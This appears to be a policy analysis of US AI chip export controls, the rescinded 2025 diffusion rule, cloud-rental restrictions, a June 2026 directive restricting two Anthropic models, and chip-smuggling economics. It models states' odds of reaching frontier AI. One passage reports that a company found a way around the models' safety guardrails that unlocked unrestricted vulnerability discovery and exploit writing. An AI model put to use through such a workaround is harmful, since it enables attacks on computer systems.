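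Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a January 2026 hearing that China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" if Nvidia could sell its chips freely. This is the only official statement about that alternative, and it came without any method to support it.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists techniques that improved the training of language models, estimates how much compute developers used to create each one, and asks how many they could still have created under a compute cap. Developers could have found about half of the techniques even with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The paper concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in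 rival states. I expect that to hold more for ideas than for finished models, because a company that discovers a technique on a few chips still needs a great many to train a frontier model with it.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that controls had hindered innovation. Companies affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But this is weak evidence that the controls failed. A company that loses its supplier has to spend money finding a replacement, so its research budget would go up even if the controls were hurting it badly.

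China's compute in a world without controls can only be estimated roughly. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and the other newly restricted destinations had been contributing 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China alone had gone on to acquire that share of the world's AI chips, it would have had between 3 million and 3.75 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, rather than the roughly 2 million it actually had. On this estimate, the controls reduced China's compute by between a third and a half.

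At one doubling every six months, that loss equals 3.5 to 5.5 months of growth. But models lagged by only about half as much as the compute gap alone would suggest. If the same ratio applies here, the controls account for roughly 1.5 to 2.5 of the seven months.

This estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. American companies have increased their spending so fast since 2023 that China's share might have fallen even without the controls, in which case the controls had less effect than estimated. But a Chinese industry with free access to the best chips might have grown faster than Nvidia's past sales suggest, in which case they had more.

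### From months of lag to frontier odds

The last step is to turn months of lag into p, the frontier odds. Suppose that success means having a model at least as good as the best American one at some chosen date a few years from now. Suppose also that the lag on that date follows a normal distribution, with an average of seven months and a standard deviation of six. Then p is the probability that the lag is zero or less:

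$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{\text{average lag}}{6}\right),$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. With a seven-month average, p is 12%, which is consistent with Lin's estimate of 20% or less. Without controls the average would be shorter and p would be higher.

| Months of lag due to the controls | Average lag without them | p without them | Fall in p, in percentage points |
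|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 12% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 18% | 6 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 23% | 11 |
| 5.5 | 1.5 | 40% | 28 |

The first row applies if Chinese developers have worked around the controls completely, and the last applies if a shortage of compute delays models month for month. The evidence is compatible with a fall of between 0 and 30 points, and about 5 to 10 points seems most likely. The standard deviation is a guess, but the middle of the range isn't very sensitive to it. With 2.5 months of the lag due to the controls, a standard deviation of three months gives a fall of 6 points and one of twelve months gives 7. The result depends much more on how long the lag would have been without the controls, which is the number with the least evidence behind it. The effect could even be negative in the long run, if being cut off pushes China to build a chip industry that it would not have built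 otherwise.

In the earlier example, with V at $500 billion, controls brought the price of restraint down to zero. For a state with China's odds, controls lower the price but don't eliminate it. If p would be 20% without controls and an attempt would cost $20 billion, the state could ask for $80 billion. With controls, p falls to 12% and the cost rises to $25 billion, so the state could still ask for $35 billion, and controls replace a little over half of the payment.

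The price would be higher still if the deal also covered models slightly behind the best, because China will probably have those models with or without the controls. Under the same assumptions, China has about an 80% chance of being no more than a year behind the American frontier with the controls, and about a 90% chance without them.

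## Limits by country: the 2025 diffusion rule and what followed

The chip controls on China left many other countries free to buy as many AI chips as they could pay for. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that would have capped chip imports by most of these countries. BIS never enforced it, but the rule's numerical limits on AI computing power make it possible to estimate how it would have changed their chances of developing frontier AI.

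The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) interpreted the rule as an attempt to limit frontier development to the United States and a select group of allies. The official reason was similar. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mentions the risks of "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models and largest clusters", which covers their spread to any country, not only China.

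### The three tiers

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divides countries into three groups that commentators call tiers.

The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in those countries could import chips for use there without a licence and without limit. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which still faced a presumption of denial. The middle tier was everyone else, about 150 countries.

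The diffusion rule put India, Israel and Switzerland in the same group as Yemen. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that India's history of nonalignment and Switzerland's neutrality counted against them. Poland and the Baltic states also missed the top tier, possibly because the US government doubted that they could stop chips from being re-exported.

BIS would presume approval of export licenses for a middle-tier country until the chips it had licensed reached a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, and would refuse licenses after that. The cap covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole and did not count chips delivered before 2025. A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100% by giving assurances to the United States.

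A buyer could get chips outside the cap in two ways. It could import a small number each year without a licence, or it could apply to become an approved data centre operator (a "validated end user" in the rule), with its own allowance in each country where it had approval.

| Route for a middle-tier country | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
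| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, by the end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, by the end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| Approved national operator, during 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Companies from the top tier could get a broader approval that covered many countries at once. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier, and American companies had to keep half of it in the United States. They could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier. For a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is about what OpenAI had in 2025, 7% is 119,000. So one large American company could have installed more than twice India's cap in India.

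Among other conditions, approved operators had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, open their records to on-site reviews, and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. The rooms that held their servers could have no windows. An applicant for a national approval also had to explain how it would show that its chips were still in the country, for example by timing the chips' responses to signals from nearby secure servers. The controls on China give BIS no comparable oversight.

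### What the cap allowed

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap came to

$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 49{,}900 \text{ H100s}.$$

CSIS puts the cost of that many chips at roughly $1.25 billion. It also says that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's TPP, so the cap allowed about as much computing power as six GPT-4 clusters.

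By 2025 the leading developers were well beyond that. xAI's fleet had about 230,000 chips in June 2025. Even if none was more powerful than an H100, a middle-tier country's entire three-year allowance was 22% of that fleet.

The figure for 2026 is an extrapolation. If the largest fleet doubled every six months, as OpenAI's total compute has done, it would have reached about 920,000 H100-equivalents by June 2026, and the cap would be 5% of it. If it doubled only once in the year, it would have reached 460,000, and the cap would be 11% of it.

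A country that used its allowance on newer chips could have done less 8-bit training with it. The cap allowed about 14,100 of Nvidia's B300s, whose TPP is based on their 4-bit speed. At 8 bits, those chips would do the work of only about 32,000 H100s.

A country at the cap could still have trained a large model. The rule set its threshold for an advanced model at 10²⁶ training operations. If a country put all 49,900 H100s in one cluster and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in 59 days. The same run would take almost five years on the 1,700 chips of a small order, which fits the official description of small orders in *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

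A capped country would struggle to keep up as frontier training runs grow. The AI company Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that American labs increase their training compute fivefold each year. At that rate, the size of a frontier run would grow from 10²⁶ operations to 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years, and the same 49,900 chips would need four years to complete the larger run.

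### Training and use

Besides capping chips, the rule limited frontier development by placing a worldwide licence requirement on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are all that anyone needs to run a copy of it. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights. BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of denial if the user was a company based outside the top tier.

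BIS extended this to models trained abroad, using the same kind of foreign direct product rule it applies to chips. Weights produced in a data centre full of controlled chips fell under US jurisdiction wherever it was located. An Indian company that trained such a model in India would have needed a US licence to pass the weights to another Indian company.

Without permission from BIS, approved operators could not train a model above the threshold in a middle-tier country, or rent out chips anywhere for a middle-tier company to train one. So the chips in a middle-tier country that were exempt from the cap through the operator programme could not be used to reach the frontier unless BIS allowed it. The provisions on ordinary licences under the country cap contain no such ban, though BIS could have added one as a condition.

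Operators could use those chips for almost anything else. They could run finished models for customers, or adapt an advanced model with further training, as long as this took no more than 25% of the operations in the original training. People in middle-tier countries could keep using American models over the internet. Under the rule, this would change only if the United States placed equivalent limits on computing at home.

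The weight control did not apply to published models. BIS also would not control any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published one, so the threshold rose as published models improved. In principle, a middle-tier developer could avoid the control by promising to publish its weights. CSIS doubted that this would work, because the developer would probably have to rent the chips and could not prove beforehand that it would keep the promise.

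Because the diffusion rule left most access in place, it did little to raise V, the extra value to a state of having its own frontier AI. But that access always ran through American or allied companies, so a government that worried about being cut off would have had some reason to value its own AI more.

### The odds of a middle-tier state

China was about 15 months behind in compute, and its models were seven months behind. The same ratio gives a rough estimate for India under the cap. India's 49,900 H100s would be one thirty-fourth of what OpenAI had in 2025, which would put India about 30 months behind in compute if compute doubles every six months. Its models would then lag by about 14 months. With the same six-month standard deviation as before, India's chance of catching up would be just under 1%.

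If India gave assurances and doubled its cap, the lag would fall to between 11 and 12 months and the odds would rise to about 3%. But if OpenAI's compute kept growing at the same pace to the end of 2027, the odds would be close to zero with either cap. Switzerland would have had the same number of chips and, by this method, the same odds.

These figures are probably too high, because they assume that the state gives all its chips to one developer and that its engineers are as good as China's at making up for a shortage. But counting chips bought before 2025 would raise the figures, because the state could add those chips to its allowance.

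The odds without the rule are much less certain. India had large plans, and CSIS mentions a three-gigawatt data centre campus announced by the industrialist Mukesh Ambani. Its projected cost was $20–30 billion, compared with $1.25 billion for all the chips under the cap. But a state also needs people who have trained models of this size, and it cannot get them quickly by spending money.

Under the price formula, with V at $500 billion and an attempt costing $20 billion, a state can ask for payment only if its odds are above 4%. If India's odds would have been 8% without the cap, it could have asked for $20 billion, and the cap would have reduced that to zero. If they would have been 3%, India could not have asked for any payment, so the cap saved nothing. Switzerland has a smaller economy, so its V is presumably lower. At $100 billion, it would need odds above 20%, which is hard to believe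 for a country its size.

On these numbers, the cap would have reduced the price of restraint for a handful of states at most. India may be one, and so may the Gulf states, which have cheap energy and governments willing to invest for decades. The effect on the Gulf states is unclear, though, because they already needed a licence for every advanced chip. CSIS thought the United Arab Emirates would welcome a rule that made clear what it could have.

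The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* criticised BIS for giving India and the Solomon Islands the same allowance. But an equal cap has some merit as a way of lowering the odds that a country builds frontier AI. The Solomon Islands would never have come near 49,900 H100s, so the cap would have meant only paperwork there. It would have stopped only the countries that tried to build something large, which are the ones that might have wanted payment to hold back.

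A cap on each country is weaker against countries that work together. Ten middle-tier states that pooled their allowances would have had about 499,000 H100s, or 29% of OpenAI's 2025 total. CSIS expected some pooling. The states would have had to train across several sites or agree on whose territory to use, but their odds of success would have been well above any one state's.

### Who supported the rule, who opposed it, and how it ended

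Anthropic supported the rule strongly and asked the Trump administration to strengthen it. Its main concern was China, which it said could use any delay to smuggle chips through third countries. It also wanted American companies to build the coming wave of AI data centres in America. (Anthropic develops frontier models itself, so a rule that made this harder abroad would have spared it some competitors.)

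The cloud companies had different interests. According to SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, the rule arguably made it easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon to deploy chips overseas. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it past the 7% limit for a single country. One of its executives published a series of posts against the rule. Nvidia, which would have lost sales, also opposed it.

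Allied governments and other partners also protested. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* pointed out that the cap divided the European Union's single market, because only some members were in the top tier. Rhodium also thought that fixed limits on chips risked becoming obsolete as AI changed.

CSIS warned that wealthy middle-tier states might respond by building less advanced chips of their own and relying on published Chinese models. But it predicted that the Trump administration would probably embrace and expand the rule, because it gave Washington something to bargain with.

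That prediction was wrong. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. According to Kharon, a research company that follows sanctions and export controls, BIS's reasons included the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had reduced to what it called "second-tier status".

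The administration preferred deals with individual governments. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* warned that a patchwork of such deals could make it easier to divert chips to China.

The text of the rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster says this left companies unsure about the parts that restated older BIS guidance. BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights and the worldwide licence requirement for chips. It kept an exception that lets private companies receive controlled chips to develop, make or store them.

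So the cap never applied to any state. At most, the rule affected decisions made between January and May 2025, when a government planning a large cluster had reason to think it would soon use up its allowance.

### The licences for five countries

The rule that removed the cap added a narrower restriction. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. The rule also restored the older licence requirements for several groups of countries that BIS considers sensitive. India and Switzerland, which the planned cap would have covered, are not among the five countries or in any of these groups, so they now face no country limit.

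BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the five countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with someone the United States didn't approve, especially in China. The same rule restricts foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Chinese companies were already well established in some of these places. CSIS expected Malaysia's data centre capacity to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to be leasing 628 megawatts of that. In Indonesia, Tencent had promised $500 million for a third data centre by 2030.

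The exemption for American companies shows that this licence has a very different purpose from the cap. A company that is based in the United States, or owned by one that is, can receive chips in the five countries without the licence if the seller meets certain reporting requirements. The diffusion rule also favoured American companies, but it limited how much computing power they could install in each country and which models they could train there. BIS has dropped both limits. It is now concerned with who holds the chips, so Malaysia may have any amount of computing power as long as the owners are trustworthy.

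The new licences also affect frontier odds differently from the cap. They are meant to lower China's odds. If BIS licenses an honest Malaysian buyer, Malaysia's odds stay about the same, and so does the price of its restraint. Under the cap, even an honest buyer would have had to stop when the country reached 49,900 H100s. The new licences can still lower Malaysia's odds if BIS is slow or refuses many applications, but that would be a side effect.

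BIS has also told governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the export control system. A country in the middle could therefore lose access to chips because of what its companies do for China, even if it has no plans to build frontier AI.

One part of the rule does affect what the five countries could build for themselves. When a designer orders an advanced chip from a manufacturer such as TSMC, BIS presumes the chip is a controlled AI chip until someone shows otherwise. The November rule gives designers in countries under the licence requirement fewer ways to rebut that presumption. A company in Singapore or Brazil that wanted to design its own processors to depend less on Nvidia would find it harder to have them made.

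## Restrictions on cloud computing and on AI models

A developer can train a model on chips in another country by renting time on them from a cloud provider. It sends its code and data over the internet and downloads the finished model. A ban on selling chips to Chinese companies does little to prevent this, because the chips belong to the provider and stay where they are.

Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity this way was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or install them in its own data centre in Japan, could still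 rent them from a Japanese provider. Estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 2 million inside China.

Renting computing power raises p, the chance that a state under chip controls reaches the frontier. It can also lower c, the cost of an attempt, because a developer that gives up halfway can stop paying rent, while one that bought its chips has to find a buyer for them.

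### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over rentals by adding remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control under the Export Control Reform Act. According to BillTrack50's summary, *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill covers a foreign person who uses a US-controlled item over a network from a different location, if that use poses a serious national security risk.

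The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. According to the Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), existing law does not explicitly address remote access. The legislation was still pending on 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

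### The end-use control of November 2026

BIS acted without the new law by regulating the chip instead of the rental. Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. (The licences for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, came in the same rule but are a separate requirement.)

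Suppose a Japanese company is buying 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a customer in Singapore. Whether the chip seller needs a licence depends first on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If the parent is Chinese, the control can apply even though the customer is in Singapore and the chips are in Japan. If the customer is an independent Indian company, it can rent all 2,000.

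The threshold for the amount of computing power is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. The 1,000 chips in the example exceed it, so the seller needs a licence. Only about 214 of Nvidia's newer B300s would reach the threshold, because each has much more processing performance.

The Japanese company can't avoid the rule by renting out 400 H100s at each of two sites if BIS considers them linked data centres, because BIS would then count the two rentals together as 800 H100s. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

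The control also applies after the sale. Suppose the company starts by renting out 700 H100s, which is under the threshold, and a year later wants to rent out 1,000. That counts as a change of use, and the company itself now needs a licence. This is true even if the chips arrived inside a foreign-made server. US rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption is not available here.

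BIS reviews these applications case by case. A Chinese company could therefore get permission to rent Blackwell chips in Japan while still facing a presumption of denial if it tried to buy them.

Data centres that were already above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a provider that wants to keep buying American chips, but less so to one that already has all it needs. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable, so some providers may challenge them.

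### How much the cloud rule could lower China's odds

A developer below the threshold could not realistically train a frontier model on those chips alone. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level that the abandoned diffusion rule used to define an advanced model. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s even for models that were cheap to train.

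A Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s at each of a hundred unconnected data centres, for a total of 75,000. It could use them to run trained models for its customers or to test ideas on small models. Using them together for one large training run would presumably count as linking the sites. So the rule is better suited to stopping frontier training than to limiting a company's total computing power, provided the data centres know who their customers are.

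The rule has two other gaps. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, but a company can train a language model on the same chips, and the data centre's operator may not be able to tell what the company is using them for. The rule also requires a licence only when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so it presumably doesn't cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act could let BIS control those rentals.

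The earlier estimates for China give a rough idea of what full enforcement might achieve. If Chinese companies rent 670,000 H100-equivalents and enforcement cut off all of them, their total would fall from about 2.7 million to 2 million, a loss of about two and a half months of growth if compute doubles every six months. Since China's models have lagged by only about half as much as its compute, their average lag might grow from seven months to a little over eight. The odds of catching up would fall from 12% to about 9%. With V at $500 billion and an attempt costing $25 billion, China could then ask for about $20 billion to renounce frontier AI, down from $35 billion.

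At the other end of the range, with 9 million rented chips, Chinese companies would have had about as much computing power as American ones. The seven-month lag would then have some other cause, and this method couldn't be used to estimate the effect of losing the chips, although that effect would probably be much larger.

### The June 2026 directive

Five months before the cloud rule, the US government briefly restricted the use of finished models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, as DW reported. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatening criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

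The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Under export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the country can count as an export, which officials call a "deemed export".

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Mayer Brown, drawing on press reports, says that a US company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safety guardrails. The workaround reportedly gave users unrestricted use of the models' ability to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) identifies the company as Amazon and adds that, according to the administration, Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the concerns. The reported worry was hacking, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the government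 was trying to stop other countries from building frontier AI.

Anthropic said it had no technically feasible way to block only foreigners at such short notice. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Mayer Brown considers the order's legal basis novel. Lutnick treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had taken the opposite position on cloud software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. He also required licences for people from every country, relying on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

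On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 remained under the original order. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

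Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added a classifier, a program that screens the model's use, to block attempts to exploit security flaws. Kanchwala reported in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) that Anthropic then restored access gradually.

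Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A foreign government that depends on American models could reasonably conclude that a single cabinet secretary can cut off its access within days. The restriction was temporary, but its withdrawal did not settle whether the US government could impose another.

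### Denying development and denying use

Withholding the means to build lowers p. It doesn't change V, the extra value of owning frontier AI over buying access, as long as the state can still use other countries' models. Withholding finished models barely changes p but raises V, because bought access is worth less if someone can switch it off.

To put numbers on this, let F be the value of having frontier AI of one's own, A the value of dependable access, and q the probability, in the state's own estimate, that access will last. If it gets nothing from access that fails, then V = F − qA and

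$$m = \max(0,\; p(F - qA) - c).$$

In the earlier example, F was $800 billion and A was $300 billion. The table holds c at $20 billion to separate the effects on p and V from any effect on cost.

| | p | q | V | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 10% | 1 | $500 billion | $30 billion |
| Denial of chips and computing services | 5% | 1 | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| Denial of finished models | 10% | 2/3 | $600 billion | $40 billion |
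| Both | 5% | 2/3 | $600 billion | $10 billion |

A government that wants to pay less for restraint should therefore withhold chips and keep selling access to models. If it withholds only access to models, it pays $10 billion more than if it restricted neither. If it withholds both, it saves less than if it withheld only chips.

How much a loss of trust raises the price of restraint depends on the state's odds of success. Each fall of ten percentage points in q adds $30 billion to V. For a state with odds of 10%, that adds $3 billion to the price. For a state with odds of 1%, it adds nothing, because an attempt becomes worth only $300 million more and would still cost far more than it was worth. The June directive applied to every foreign country, and most have odds closer to 1% than to 10%, so it probably had little effect on the total price of restraint.

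The interruption itself also cost little in these terms. If a state expected to lose access for 18 days every year, A would fall by about 5%, or $15 billion. At odds of 10%, that would add $1.5 billion to the price. A government has more reason to worry that the next cutoff will be permanent or come during a cyberattack.

A state may also respond by building a model well short of the frontier. Suppose it has only a 1% chance of reaching the frontier, thinks there is a 20% chance of losing foreign access, and could build a weaker model that would be worth $100 billion to it if that happened. The expected value of this backup is about $20 billion, so the state would want about $20 billion more to promise to build no large models at all. But a deal that barred only frontier AI could let it keep the backup, and the payment wouldn't have to cover it.

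Cloud restrictions can affect both sides of this distinction. Under the November rule, a provider faces the same licensing problem whether it rents 800 H100s to a Chinese bank to run a finished model or to a laboratory to train a new one. The diffusion rule, by contrast, restricted large training runs but let the same data centres run finished models for customers. The November rule may also make national AI more valuable to China, because Chinese companies now have more reason to want chips at home even if they only run existing models.

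### Evidence from 2026 that denial makes national AI more valuable

*Sovereign by necessity?*, by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, makes the argument most directly. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access in June without warning or any remedy in their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a state which relies on foreign models for its cyber defence has a serious security exposure, and that building national capability is becoming "a strategic imperative". A fall in q would look like this in practice. But their conclusion is an expert judgement about what states should want, so it can't show how much more any government would now pay.

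They don't expect most states to reach the frontier. They say the cost of the leading systems grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power. They recommend that other states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware, and keep published models as a backup. Most of these measures would protect a state against being cut off but wouldn't give it a chance of overtaking American developers.

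Published models limit how far V can rise, because nobody can take back a copy that a state has already downloaded. If these models were worth $200 billion to the state in the example, losing all other foreign access would raise V from $500 billion to $600 billion rather than $800 billion. At odds of 10%, the price would then be $40 billion.

Their usefulness as a backup depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July 2026 test by the British and American governments of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times in ten for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would probably have got less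 out of them.

Axios reported that the withdrawal had created uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities it weakened. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific. These reactions came while the models were unavailable, and some of the concern may have faded once access returned.

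A national budget would be stronger evidence than a statement, but only if the government adopted it after 12 June 2026 and cited the directive as a reason. Mukesh Ambani announced India's three-gigawatt data centre campus well before the directive, and the proposal for mid-sized economies to develop frontier models together dates from 2025, so neither qualifies. Many governments already wanted national AI for the sake of jobs, their own languages or prestige, so their total spending doesn't show how much the directive added.

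The directive could raise the price of restraint most for joint projects. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states pool their capability by region. Suppose a group of states has a 3% chance of succeeding together, values its own frontier AI at $500 billion more than bought access, and would have to spend $20 billion on an attempt. The attempt is worth less than it costs, so the group's price for forgoing it is zero. If distrust of American access raises that difference in value to $700 billion and also persuades the members to share enough chips and engineers to bring their chance to 5%, the attempt is worth $15 billion more than it costs, and they could ask for that much to give it up.

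## Incentives to evade, under denial and under a paid deal

Export controls make a restricted chip worth more inside China than outside it, and a smuggler can earn the difference. Say a server costs K abroad and sells for R in China. With probability d the authorities catch the smuggler before the sale, seize the server and impose a fine F. Smuggling then pays on average as long as

$$d < \frac{R-K}{R+F}.$$

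According to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. Two of the orders it describes were worth $103 million and $120 million, so a fine of about twice the sale seems plausible as a value for F. The table uses that fine and the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips.

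| | Price in the US | Price in China | Smuggling pays if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $500,000 | $590,000 | 5% |
| April 2026 | $550,000 | $1 million | 15% |
| November 2026 | about $600,000 | about $3 million | 27% |

The first two rows use prices that Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) collected for Reuters. Their sources said the price rose sharply after US authorities prosecuted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. So a successful prosecution also raises the reward for smugglers still in business.

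Along with enforcement, growing Chinese demand for computing power pushed up prices, and Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* also mentions a Chinese customs freeze on chips that Washington had approved. The latest prices may overstate what smugglers earn, since resellers in Shenzhen said they had no B300 servers left, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by 方 (2026) in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

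With a fine of twice the sale, the threshold cannot exceed one third, however high the price. But the United States can only fine people it can reach. A smuggler who risked losing only the server would go ahead in November at any d below 80%.

### What the buyer risks

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so a Chinese reseller has little to fear from its own government. Buyers have somewhat more to lose. Pan and colleagues found that many Chinese technology companies avoided holding the servers on their own books for fear of US sanctions, and Nvidia does not service smuggled machines. A company with a licence to buy H200s could also lose that licence.

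Under export controls, smuggling chips does not break any promise by the Chinese state. The United States already withholds the chips China most wants, so it has little left to take away as punishment.

Smuggling raises p, the state's odds of reaching the frontier, but it costs more than buying legally, so the cost of an attempt, c, stays higher than it would be without controls. To add 100,000 H100-equivalents, measured at 8 bits, Chinese buyers would need about 5,500 B300 servers, which would cost $16.5 billion at the November price and $3.3 billion in the United States. The servers would add 5% to China's compute and, by the earlier method, raise its odds by about 0.7 percentage points. With V at $500 billion, that increase is worth roughly $3.4 billion.

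So a state that cared only about reaching the frontier would not pay November's prices. Companies pay them because the chips also earn money. In April a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month. At that rent, it would recover its 7 million yuan price in about three years, not counting running costs.

### How many chips got through

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It repeatedly simulated two smuggling routes, using press reports for the size and number of orders. In one, shell companies bought small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, real cloud companies acted as fronts, bought large batches directly and sent some of them on to China. The median estimate was that smuggled chips supplied 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to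 40%.

The figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which combines two estimates. One starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for false reports and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled them up for undetected smuggling, and got about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each sells, and gives about 700,000. In the combined estimate, smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

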